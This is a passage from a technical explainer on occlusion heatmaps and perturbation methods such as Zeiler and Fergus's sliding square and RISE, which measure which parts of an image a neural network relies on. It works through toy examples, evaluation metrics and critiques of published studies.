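# Occlusion heatmaps and meaningful perturbation: finding which parts of an input a model relies on

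## What it means to measure importance by hiding part of an input

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "ladybug" or "washbasin". Most image classifiers today are neural networks with millions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which part of a particular picture produced a particular answer. Occlusion methods instead cover part of the picture, run the network again and record how far the number for the class falls. A large fall means that the network relied on the covered part, at least in this picture and with this covering. Repeating the measurement across the whole picture and colouring each place by the size of its fall produces an occlusion heatmap.

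In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the idea of measuring importance by hiding part of an input to John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference. If two cases are alike in all but one circumstance and their outcomes differ, that circumstance contributed to the difference. They count 26 published methods that explain a model by removing features from its input, such as a pixel, a patch of an image or a patient's age.

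### The score and the drop

The score is the number that rises or falls when part of the input is hidden. For a classifier, it can be a logit, which is the raw value the network computes for a class, or a probability, which the network gets by rescaling the logits into values that add up to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses logits, while *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses probabilities. The choice can change the heatmap. For example, covering a ladybug's spots may leave the logit for "ladybug" unchanged but lower its probability by raising the logit for "leaf beetle". Models that write text have no fixed list of classes, so *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests a model that gives written answers about a picture, uses the log-likelihood that the model assigns to its own answer.

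Write x for the image and f(x) for its score, and cut the image into numbered patches. The importance of patch i is then

R_i = f(x) − f(x with patch i replaced).

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) defines occlusion analysis with essentially this formula. The replacement can be written precisely using a mask m, which equals 1 where the original pixels stay and 0 where a fill r replaces them. The altered image is then m·x + (1 − m)·r, where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. For R_i, the mask is 0 on patch i and 1 everywhere else.

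R_i is negative when the patch lowers the score. A group of pixels can also lower the score together. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used image network, classifies as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. When all but a selection of its pixels are masked, the confidence rises to 0.757.

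### Three choices behind every heatmap

The formula measures the effect of hiding one patch at a time, but we can also hide several together. Designing a method means choosing which parts to hide together, what to fill them with, and how to display the resulting scores.

The choice of which parts to hide depends heavily on how much computation it requires. Hiding each patch of a 7 × 7 grid one at a time takes 50 runs of the network, including one on the untouched image. Trying every combination of the 49 patches would take 2^49 runs, about 563 trillion, so some methods sample combinations at random and others search for one good combination. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, and nobody knows an efficient exact method for any NP-hard problem.

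The fill may be grey, black, a blurred copy of the image, random noise or newly generated content. Each of these replaces the patch with other content. R_i compares the network's output on the original image with its output on the altered one, so any drop depends on both the patch and the fill.

A method can summarize its results as one number per patch or as a set of patches. The number may be the drop in the model's score when only that patch is hidden, or the average drop from hiding it across many combinations of other hidden patches. Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing credit, are averages of this kind.

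Covert and colleagues divide the choices slightly differently, into the fill, the output under study and the summary, with the grouping of parts included in the summary. Once the score is fixed, this changes only how the choices are classified. Sarpong and Commey state the consequence of having to make such choices: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

### A classifier with four patches

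A toy classifier, small enough to check by hand, takes an image with four patches, a, b, c and d, each either visible or hidden. Its score f is 0.9 if c and at least one of a and b are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Patch c could be a bird's head, a and b its two wings, and d the sky.

| Visible patches | Hidden patches | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | none | 0.9 |
| b, c, d | a | 0.9 |
| a, c, d | b | 0.9 |
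| a, b, d | c | 0.1 |
| a, b, c | d | 0.9 |
| c, d | a, b | 0.1 |
| a, c | b, d | 0.9 |
| b, c | a, d | 0.9 |
| c | a, b, d | 0.1 |

Hiding one patch at a time lowers the score by 0, 0, 0.8 and 0 for a, b, c and d, so the heatmap has a single bright square at c. The zero for the sky, d, is right because hiding it never changes the score, whatever else is hidden. The zeros for the wings, a and b, are misleading because they suggest that the wings matter no more than the sky. Hiding one wing has no effect while the other is visible, but hiding both lowers the score by the full 0.8.

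In the deletion game, the task is instead to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. Here that region is {c}. Removing {a, b} also makes the score collapse, and removing a or b alone does not, but a search would miss this set because it is larger than {c}. In the preservation game, the task is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. Two equally small regions qualify, {a, c} and {b, c}, and nothing in the classifier gives a reason to choose one over the other.

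"Important" can mean at least three things, even for one image and one fully known function. Patch c is the only patch that matters when each is hidden on its own. Hiding c is enough to destroy the prediction, but keeping only c is not enough to preserve it, because c by itself scores 0.1. If a patch counts as important when it belongs to a set that preserves the prediction, patch a matters if the search happens to return {a, c}, but not if it returns {b, c}. Someone who sees only one of these pictures cannot work out the others.

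The deletion and preservation answers constrain each other because every minimal deletion set shares a patch with every minimal preserved set. The deletion set {c} shares c with both preserved sets, {a, c} and {b, c}, while {a, b} shares a with the first and b with the second. A deletion set must overlap {a, c}, for example, because hiding only patches outside it would leave the score at 0.9. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* credits the general result to Ignatiev and colleagues, who worked with models that formal logic can describe.

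The argument works for the toy example because uncovering more of the image never lowers the score. This does not hold for real classifiers. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels in a photograph of a ladybug that was enough for ResNet50 to classify it as "ladybug" with everything else masked. Uncovering at most 20 more pixels changed the classification to "eft", a young newt, although ResNet50 classifies the whole photograph as "ladybug". Hiding everything except the small set and those extra pixels therefore changes the prediction, even though the pixels that suffice for it are still visible.

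The toy also has only two possible scores, so it is always clear whether a prediction has been preserved. In the washbasin photograph, by contrast, the minimal set of pixels that kept "washbasin" as the top class gave it a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. A preservation game that requires only the same top class can return a much smaller region than one that requires the same confidence.

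### Redundant evidence in trained networks

Hiding one part of an input at a time can miss parts that matter when either of two parts is enough to produce the same output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. A gradient map, which measures how fast the output would change under an infinitesimal change to each input, is also zero for both.

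Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built the same situation for a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On a background of random noise, they optimised two patches until either one alone produced the same output as both together. They then compared how nine explanation methods divided the credit between the patches. Extremal perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the score high, tended to pick one patch and ignore the other. The correlation between the credit it gave to the two was −0.68, the lowest of the nine. This is expected of a preservation game, because keeping the second patch would add area without raising the score. In a separate test, the same method gave the least credit to a decoy patch that the researchers had designed to have no effect on the score, so its choices were sound, although in the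 first test they left out half of the evidence.

Photographs give results similar to those from patches optimised on noise, which are an artificial test. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which one small patch is enough for a network to classify the object, even though hiding that patch does not lower the network's confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues tried to count such cases. They divided each of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence of VGG, another standard network. About 80% of the photographs had such a set with ten or fewer patches, at most about a fifth of the picture.

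The paper's figures disagree on how often a photograph has several of these sets. For the widest search, one table gives a mean of 1.87 sets per image, none sharing a patch. In another, 79% of images have exactly one set and about 18% have two or more, which implies a mean closer to 1.2. Even on the lower count, almost one photograph in five contains separate regions that would each be a valid answer to the preservation game.

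### Grading a heatmap

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) observes that explanations have no ground truth. Nobody has a list of the pixels a network really used, so researchers judge heatmaps by indirect tests.

A deletion curve plots the model's score against the fraction of pixels hidden, as pixels are hidden in order from most to least important according to the heatmap. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed the measure for image heatmaps, summarise it by the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the score dropped sharply early on.

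An insertion curve instead plots the model's score as pixels are restored, in the same order, to a blurred or blank image. A large area under the curve is good.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognizes the bird at all. That interpretation is fair if the score stays near 1 and then drops sharply, but a score that declines gradually can give the same area. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) still uses occlusion heatmaps as its baseline on these tests, and reports an insertion area of 57.2% and a deletion area of 18.7% for them.

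The toy classifier gives these areas for three possible orderings, with straight lines drawn between the points:

| Claimed order of importance | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b, d | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| c, d, a, b | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a, c, b, d | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The one-at-a-time heatmap ranks c highest and leaves a, b and d tied at zero. It therefore fits both of the orders that begin with c, and its insertion area can be 0.6 or 0.4 depending on how the tie is broken. The deletion and insertion measures can also disagree about which order is better. The order c, d, a, b scores better than the order a, c, b, d on deletion but worse on insertion.

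Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three other measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after hiding a chosen set, which matches the deletion game. Sufficiency is the fall after hiding everything else, which matches the preservation game, so a low value is good. For {c} in the toy, both are 0.8, which is the best possible value for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency. Infidelity compares a heatmap's predicted drop with the actual drop, including when several parts are hidden at once. Hiding a and b together lowers the score by 0.8, but the one-at-a-time heatmap predicts a drop of 0 + 0. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral, because each measure tests a different claim about the model, and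 that whoever chooses one should be able to justify it for the use at hand.

The pointing game relies on human labels instead. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version in which a heatmap for "dog" counts as a hit if its highest point lies on, or within 15 pixels of, a dog that annotators have marked. The score is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

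Scores in this game should be compared with a baseline, because always pointing at the centre of the image already scores 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, where objects tend to be large and central, and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO collection. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) breaks ties between pixels at random, because accepting any tied pixel would give a perfect score to a completely uniform map.

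A more basic difficulty is that the labels record where the object is, but the network may be using something else. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that even a faithful heatmap will score fewer hits if the classifier uses the object's surroundings. Suppose patch c of the toy classifier showed a road, and patches a and b showed the car on it. A correct one-at-a-time heatmap for "car" would peak on the road and score a miss.

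## Sliding a grey square over the image: Zeiler and Fergus

In 2012 a neural network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues reached an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 26.1% for second place. The error rate does not show how the network got its answers. If boats nearly always appear on water, a network that responds only to water will still label most boats correctly. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether an image classifier finds the object in the picture or only uses its surroundings. They covered one part of the picture at a time with a grey square and recorded how the output changed.

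### The procedure

Their network has eight layers. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, and they trained it on 1.3 million photographs. The occlusion test leaves the trained network as it is and only changes the input:

1. Run the network on the untouched image and record the score f(x), here the probability of the correct class.
2. Paste a grey square, k pixels on a side, into the top left corner and run the network again.
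3. Move the square s pixels to the right and repeat. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge and s pixels down. The step s is called the stride.
4. Store each result at the position of the square and colour the resulting grid.

Zeiler and Fergus drew two maps from these runs. One gives the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, and the other gives the most probable class. The first map plots the score rather than its drop, so low values mark the important places. Subtracting each value from f(x) turns this map into an occlusion heatmap.

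*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) stresses that the colour at each place in both maps gives the result when that place is hidden. If the label map has "tennis ball" written across a dog's face, the network predicts "tennis ball" when the face is hidden, which doesn't mean that it classifies the face as a tennis ball.

### A Pomeranian, a car wheel and an Afghan hound

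That example comes from the first of their three photographs, which shows a Pomeranian and a ball. For most positions of the square the top class stays "pomeranian". Covering the face makes the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and if the ball is still visible the top class becomes "tennis ball". This is reasonable, since the probability lost by "pomeranian" must go to other classes and the picture does contain a ball. At some other positions the top class is "keeshond" or "Pekinese", two other breeds of dog.

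The second photograph is labelled "car wheel", and the probability of that label falls most when the square covers the wheel. The other labels on its map, "racer", "cab" and "police van", are all for whole vehicles.

The third picture shows an Afghan hound along with other objects and some faces. The probability of "Afghan hound" falls when the square covers the dog. The label map is much less stable than those for the other two pictures. It contains ten classes, including four other dog breeds as well as "mortarboard", "fur coat", "neck brace" and "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* takes the confusion with "ice lolly" as a sign that the network needs further investigation. Since ten different classes rank first somewhere on the map, small disturbances are evidently enough to change the network's answer on this image, and the grey square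 may itself be one of them.

Zeiler and Fergus read the three examples as clear evidence that the network localises objects. In the 2014 conference version, they conclude that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and "not just using broad scene context". The maps support this for the three photographs, because hiding a particular part of the object lowers the probability of the correct class more than hiding an equally large piece of background.

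They are weaker evidence about context in general, because grass or water usually fills much of a picture and a single small square leaves most of it visible. A classifier that relied heavily on the grass might show hardly any drop anywhere, for the same reason that hiding one wing did nothing in the toy classifier. The paper describes a feature in the fifth layer that responds to grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it, so the network does compute something about the surroundings. Covering the whole background at once would test more directly whether the classifier relies on it.

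### What happens inside the network

Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square to check their paper's main technique, which runs the network's operations in reverse to show which pattern in the image excited a given feature map. A feature map is the grid of numbers a convolutional layer produces by sliding one of its small filters over its input, and it records how strongly the filter responds at each place. The fifth layer, the last convolutional one, has 256 feature maps. Pictures made by running the network in reverse can look convincing and still be wrong, so the technique needed an independent test.

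For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus chose the fifth-layer feature map that responded most strongly to the untouched image. They added up all the activity in that map for every position of the grey square. The total fell when the square covered the pattern shown in the picture reconstructed from the map, as it should if that picture is right.

Zeiler and Fergus also found that in two of their three example photographs, the strongest feature map responds to a different part of the image from the one the classifier depends on. In the Pomeranian photograph, the strongest map responds to the dog's face, which is also where the classifier is most sensitive. In the car photograph, the strongest map responds to text on the car, but the classifier depends on the wheel. In the third, the strongest map responds to faces, but the classifier depends on the dog, which Zeiler and Fergus attribute to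 the classifier using many feature maps together. A strong response inside the network therefore doesn't prove that the response matters to the answer, since later layers may give it little weight for the class in question.

The 2013 version contains one more occlusion experiment, which the conference version leaves out. Nothing in the design of the network tells it that one dog's left eye corresponds to another dog's left eye. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether it had learned such correspondences anyway. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and hid the same part of the face in each. Write v_i for the list of feature values that dog i produces at some layer, and ṽ_i for the list after hiding the part. The change is

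ε_i = v_i − ṽ_i.

They kept only the sign of each entry in ε_i and, for each pair of dogs, counted the entries whose signs differ (the Hamming distance). If hiding the left eye changes four features of one dog by (+, −, −, +) and the same features of another by (+, −, +, +), the distance is 1. They added up the distances over all pairs of dogs to measure inconsistency, so a low total means that hiding the part has much the same effect on every dog.

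| Hidden part | Mean sign change, layer 5 | Mean sign change, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, both eyes score well below the random parts. The nose also scores lower, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the random parts. The random squares have the same fill as the others, so pasting in a square cannot by itself explain the difference. In layer 7 the difference almost vanishes, which Zeiler and Fergus tentatively attribute to the upper layers distinguishing between breeds.

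The position of each part in the frame could explain both columns about as well. Layer 5 keeps its features in a spatial grid, unlike layer 7. In portraits taken from the front, left eyes tend to fall in roughly the same part of the frame, so hiding them disturbs the same cells of the grid, while random squares disturb different ones. Some of the apparent correspondence between parts of a dog may therefore come from their similar positions in the pictures. The experiment used five dogs and did not control for position, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

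### The number of runs

On a square image W pixels wide, the grey square has (W − k)/s + 1 positions along each row, and squaring that gives the number of masked runs. A 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel square and a stride of 8 has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions per row, so the map takes 25 × 25 = 625 masked runs, plus one run on the untouched image.

| Side of square | Stride | Positions per row | Masked runs |
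|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 7 | 49 |
| 32 | 16 | 13 | 169 |
| 32 | 8 | 25 | 625 |
| 32 | 4 | 49 | 2,401 |
| 32 | 1 | 193 | 37,249 |
| 16 | 8 | 27 | 729 |
| 64 | 8 | 21 | 441 |

The amount of computation depends mostly on the stride. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, while doubling the side of the square reduces that number by less than a third. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many masked copies of the image together.

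Zeiler and Fergus don't give the size of their square or its stride, so nobody can reproduce their maps exactly from the paper. Sarpong and Commey now ask authors to publish the assumptions behind a heatmap along with it. For a sliding square, these would include at least its size, stride and fill, and the score used.

### Size of the square

The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper best known for its gradient-based heatmap, compares occlusion maps of one photograph for the class "tiger cat", made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels on a side. It calls 35 pixels a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. Both criteria concern how the map looks, not whether it is correct.

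The size of the square also determines what the map measures. A square smaller than the dog's eye tests parts of the eye, while one that covers the whole head tests the eyes, ears and nose together and can detect evidence that is redundant within the head. The same trade-off appears outside images. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies the method to networks that detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Instead of a grey square, it uses a window of 50 consecutive measurements on one channel, which it replaces with zeros and moves 25 measurements at a time. The paper warns that overly long windows blur the location of the evidence, while very short ones may barely disturb a pattern that is spread out over time.

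When squares overlap, there is also more than one way to draw the map. *Grad-CAM* stores each drop at the centre of the square and pads the image with zeros so that the map is the same size as the original image. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) instead adds each drop to every pixel the square covered.

Suppose that the prediction depends on one tiny detail, and that the squares are 32 pixels wide with a stride of 8. Sixteen positions of the square cover the detail, and all of them produce the same drop. Storing each drop at the centre of its square gives an evenly bright block, 32 pixels wide, that doesn't show where in the block the detail lies. Adding each drop to every pixel under its square gives a peak at the detail that fades out over a region 56 pixels wide. The second map locates the detail better but spreads colour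 over a larger area. It also understates the corners, because a corner pixel lies under only one square, while a pixel in the middle of the image lies under sixteen. Dividing by the number of squares over each pixel corrects this.

### Fill

Grey was a natural choice for Zeiler and Fergus because their network subtracts the average training image from every input. A fill close to that average becomes values near zero, which is the closest the input can get to no signal. "Zeroing" a region in other papers can therefore mean filling it with average grey, if the zeros are written in after the subtraction, or with black, if they are written in before it.

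Any uniform fill changes some parts of an image more than others. A black square barely changes a black tyre but greatly changes white lettering, so part of the difference between them on the heatmap would come from the fill. The square also adds four straight edges to the image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the square with random pixel values. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) studied a network that recognises facial expressions, and covered the eyes and mouth with skin colour to avoid strong unnatural edges. A later section covers how badly an unnatural fill can distort the map.

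### Probability, logit or log-probability

Take a classifier with only two classes, "pomeranian" and "tennis ball", and suppose that the square produces these logits:

| Square covers | Logit, pomeranian | Logit, tennis ball | Probability of pomeranian | Drop in logit | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 2 | 0.982 | – | – | – |
| one ear | 5 | 2 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
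| the face | 1 | 2 | 0.269 | 5 | 0.713 | 1.295 |
| the ball | 6 | −1 | 0.999 | 0 | −0.017 | −0.017 |

Covering the face lowers the logit five times as much as covering the ear. It lowers the probability 24 times as much, and the log-probability more than 40 times as much. The ear would be practically invisible on a probability map, because the original probability is so high that losing a little evidence hardly changes it. A logit map would show the ear clearly but leave the ball blank.

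Differences in log-probability measure proportional change. A fall in probability from 1 to 0.1 counts the same as one from 0.1 to 0.01, and a drop of 0.69 in log-probability means the probability has halved. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* also measures proportional change, using one minus the ratio of the probability after masking to the original probability.

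### Negative values

The ball in the table has a negative drop because it was evidence for the competing class. *Grad-CAM* similarly suggests that regions in its maps whose removal raises the score may indicate other, confusing classes. Comparing the class's probability with its logit can test this. If the probability rises but the logit doesn't change, the square has lowered a competing class's score. If the logit also rises, either the hidden region was evidence against the class or the fill is evidence for it.

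In the facial-expression network, for example, covering the mouth of a sample subject lowered the happiness score considerably, but covering the eyes sometimes raised it. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* suggests that the network depends entirely on the mouth when the eyes are covered. This is a guess from one face, and eyes that did not look particularly happy would explain the rise just as well.

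Papers differ in which colours they use to show the sign of an effect. In *Grad-CAM*'s occlusion maps, blue marks regions that support the class and red marks regions that count against it, but more recent papers often do the opposite. Some maps don't show the sign. The EEG study adds up absolute values, so a channel that counts strongly against the diagnosis looks the same as one that counts strongly for it.

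### Chemistry diagrams and models that answer in words

The method needs only a model's output, so it can be applied to systems very different from the 2013 network. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested 40 models that accept both text and images on 473 multiple-choice questions from the US National Chemistry Olympiad (204 from local exams and 269 from national ones). Each question came with a picture, such as a chart, a molecule or a piece of apparatus.

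For the occlusion maps they slid a black square of 56 × 56 pixels over the picture with a stride of 28. The score is the log-probability of the answer letter a* that the model chose. With I for the image and Q for the question, the value at position (i, j) is

S(i, j) = log f_a*(I, Q) − log f_a*(I with the square at (i, j), Q).

The average local image measures 1,234 × 630 pixels, so the square has about 900 positions if it stays inside the frame. At each position it hides 0.4% of the image, while a 32-pixel square hides 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph.

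Cui and colleagues studied what changes when a model reasons in writing before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They compared it with direct answering on questions that the model got right both ways. Reasoning made the models more confident. The mean log-probability of the answer rose from −0.310 to −0.072 on the local exams and from −0.345 to −0.076 on the national ones, roughly a change from 0.7 to 0.93 in typical probability. The answer's probability rose on about four questions in five.

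The occlusion results were consistent with this. Cui and colleagues summarised each question by the largest absolute value of S anywhere on the image. Direct answers had large, sharply peaked values, and answers with reasoning had smaller ones. On a question about the spatial arrangement of a molecule, the map for the direct answer was concentrated on a narrow cue, such as a single methyl group. With reasoning, the map highlighted several of the groups around the decisive carbon atom. They conclude that reasoning spreads a model's reliance more evenly over the relevant parts of the picture.

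The numbers do not quite establish this, because the maximum could be lower either if reliance were spread more evenly or if the model relied less on the picture overall. It is also unclear from the description of the method whether the model wrote new reasoning for each masked image. If the original reasoning was kept, the final letter would follow largely from that text, and hiding part of the picture could hardly change it. The molecule is an illustration rather than a typical case, since the direct answer to that question was wrong and the question was therefore not included in the statistics.

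In the same paper, Cui and colleagues also removed the images entirely to test roughly how much the models use them. The accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, fell by 35.8 percentage points on the local exams and 41.3 on the national ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, scored 2.4 points higher on the local exams without the images. An occlusion map for a model like Qwen2.5-VL-3B may still have bright spots, but they would be a poor guide to how it solves chemistry problems.

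### Three sizes at every pixel

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used three square sizes instead of choosing one. They trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, and asked whether networks that predict equally well depend on the same parts of the picture. They zeroed a square around every pixel, first 3, then 17, then 65 pixels on a side, and averaged the three drops in the score, which here is the predicted rating.

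With a stride of 1, a 224-pixel image has 50,176 positions for each size, so one map takes about 150,000 runs. The study used ten separately trained copies of each of six network architectures. Mapping a single image for all 60 copies took around two hours, so mapping all 138 test images would have taken more than eleven days. Re Depaolini and Hasson judged this prohibitive and, for this method, dropped a planned comparison of whether copies of the same architecture produce the same map.

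Re Depaolini and Hasson compared the architectures with one another, using one copy of each. On average, the correlation between maps was close to zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19. For some images, different architectures agreed quite well, with correlations above 0.5. Re Depaolini and Hasson caution that maps with so much fine detail may correlate poorly for that reason alone.

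Occlusion maps were not compared between copies of the same architecture. If two copies also produced unrelated maps, the disagreement between architectures would reflect noise in the method and tell us little about the networks. Two other heatmap methods did give similar maps across copies, but that doesn't show how stable the occlusion maps are.

A coarser stride might have made the comparison feasible. Moving the 3-pixel square by 3 pixels and the larger squares by 8 still covers the whole image and needs about 7,000 runs per map, a twentieth of the original number. The full set of test images would then take about half a day.

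### Advice from pathology

Computing time is a more serious obstacle in pathology, where a scanned tissue slide can have a billion pixels, or over 15 million positions at a stride of 8. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) consider occlusion feasible only for selected portions of a slide. They still recommend it, mainly as a check on other methods. A gradient heatmap may highlight a tumour that only appears alongside whatever the network uses, and hiding the tumour tests whether the prediction depends on it.

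They advise repeating the analysis with several mask sizes to see whether the result is stable, since large masks may remove several features at once and small ones can amplify noise. They also advise against black or single-coloured squares, which don't look like any tissue, and prefer blurring the area or filling it to match the neighbouring tissue.

Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged over several square sizes, which is different from testing them in this way. Suppose a 17-pixel square produces its largest drop at a cluster of cell nuclei and a 65-pixel square at the edge of a gland. Two separate maps would show a pathologist that the location of the largest drop depends on the square's size. The average would show two moderately bright spots, or only the one at the gland if the larger square produces much larger drops.

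## Covering many patches at once: RISE and Shapley values

A large square can hide two redundant regions at once only if they are close together. In the toy classifier, which needs the bird's head c and at least one of the wings a and b, a square wide enough to cover both wings would probably cover the head too. RISE and Shapley values avoid this problem by hiding scattered sets of patches and averaging the results. Like the sliding square, they need only the network's output, not its gradients.

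### Random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, covers a random half of the picture, records the score and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel counts as important if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

Choosing separately for each pixel would work badly. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2^50,176 possible masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that slight changes scattered over single pixels can swing a network's output. They draw coarse masks instead:

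1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (kept) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into each other. The mask then has no sharp edges and takes values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window, shifted by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that the cells fall in different places each time.
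4. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims the hidden parts towards zero, and run the network.

For the derivation, ignore the blending and suppose that a mask M is either 0 or 1 at each pixel λ. The importance of the pixel is the average score over the masks that keep it:

S(λ) = E[ f(x·M) | M(λ) = 1 ].

Among the masks that keep λ, a particular mask m has probability P(m) / P(M(λ) = 1). Masks that hide λ drop out, which we can express by multiplying each term by m(λ). This gives

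S(λ) = 1/P(M(λ) = 1) · Σ_m f(x·m) · m(λ) · P(m).

The sum is an average over random masks, so a sample of N masks M_1, …, M_N can estimate it. The probability that M(λ) is 1 equals its mean E[M(λ)], and therefore

S(λ) ≈ 1/(N · E[M(λ)]) · Σ_k f(x·M_k) · M_k(λ).

The heatmap is a sum of the masks, each weighted by the score it produced. Every run contributes to every pixel, whereas a run with the sliding square only measures the area under the square. RISE uses blended masks, so a run that half-dims a pixel counts half for that pixel, and S(λ) is only approximately the average score with λ visible.

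In the toy classifier, suppose each patch is visible with probability one half. Three quarters of the masks that show the head also show a wing, so the head gets S(c) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Each wing gets 0.5 and the sky gets 0.4. The wings now rank above the sky, which the one-at-a-time heatmap did not show. The sky's 0.4 is the average score over all masks, and any irrelevant patch would receive it, so only the differences within a RISE map matter.

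### Deletion and insertion results

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and took the probability of the top class as the score. They compared the heatmaps with those from three other methods on the ImageNet validation photographs. One of these methods, LIME, divides the picture into irregular segments, hides random sets of them and fits a linear model to the scores.

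| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE has the lowest deletion area and the highest insertion area on both networks. The deletion test may favour RISE because both hide pixels by setting them to zero. But the insertion test starts from a blurred image, and RISE's lead is larger there, so this similarity can't explain all of its advantage.

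The methods also used different amounts of computation. The sliding square was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs if it stays inside the frame. LIME used 1,000 samples, and RISE used up to 18 times as many runs as the square. Part of RISE's lead may come from these extra runs, and the table doesn't show how much comes from them and how much from hiding several regions together.

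The extra runs are practical for a single photograph. Samek and colleagues produced 2.4 occlusion heatmaps a second for VGG16, using 32-pixel squares and a stride of 16. At 169 positions per map, this is about 400 runs a second, so 4,000 masks would take around ten seconds.

Petsiuk and colleagues also use the maps to examine mistakes. For a photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also predicts "cow", and the heatmap for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but the heatmap cannot establish it. The same procedure works for a captioning model if the score is the probability of the next word, given the words so far. For a street scene captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", it produces separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

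### Noise in the maps

Some RISE maps have bright patches in the background. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute these patches to sampling and find them especially where objects differ in size. Using more masks would partly remove them. The average deletion area for ResNet50 varied by only 0.0005 over three repetitions, but it is averaged over a whole dataset, so this is weak evidence that any one map is stable.

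Some of the speckle arises because, by chance, some pixels are visible in more of the masks than others, but the formula divides by the expected visibility instead of the actual visibility. Suppose the score were 0.5 for every mask, so that no pixel mattered. The map should then be flat, but with 4,000 masks it would vary randomly by about 1%. Dividing by the actual sum of the mask values at each pixel would remove this variation, though not the noise from the changing score.

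### RISE on silicon wafers

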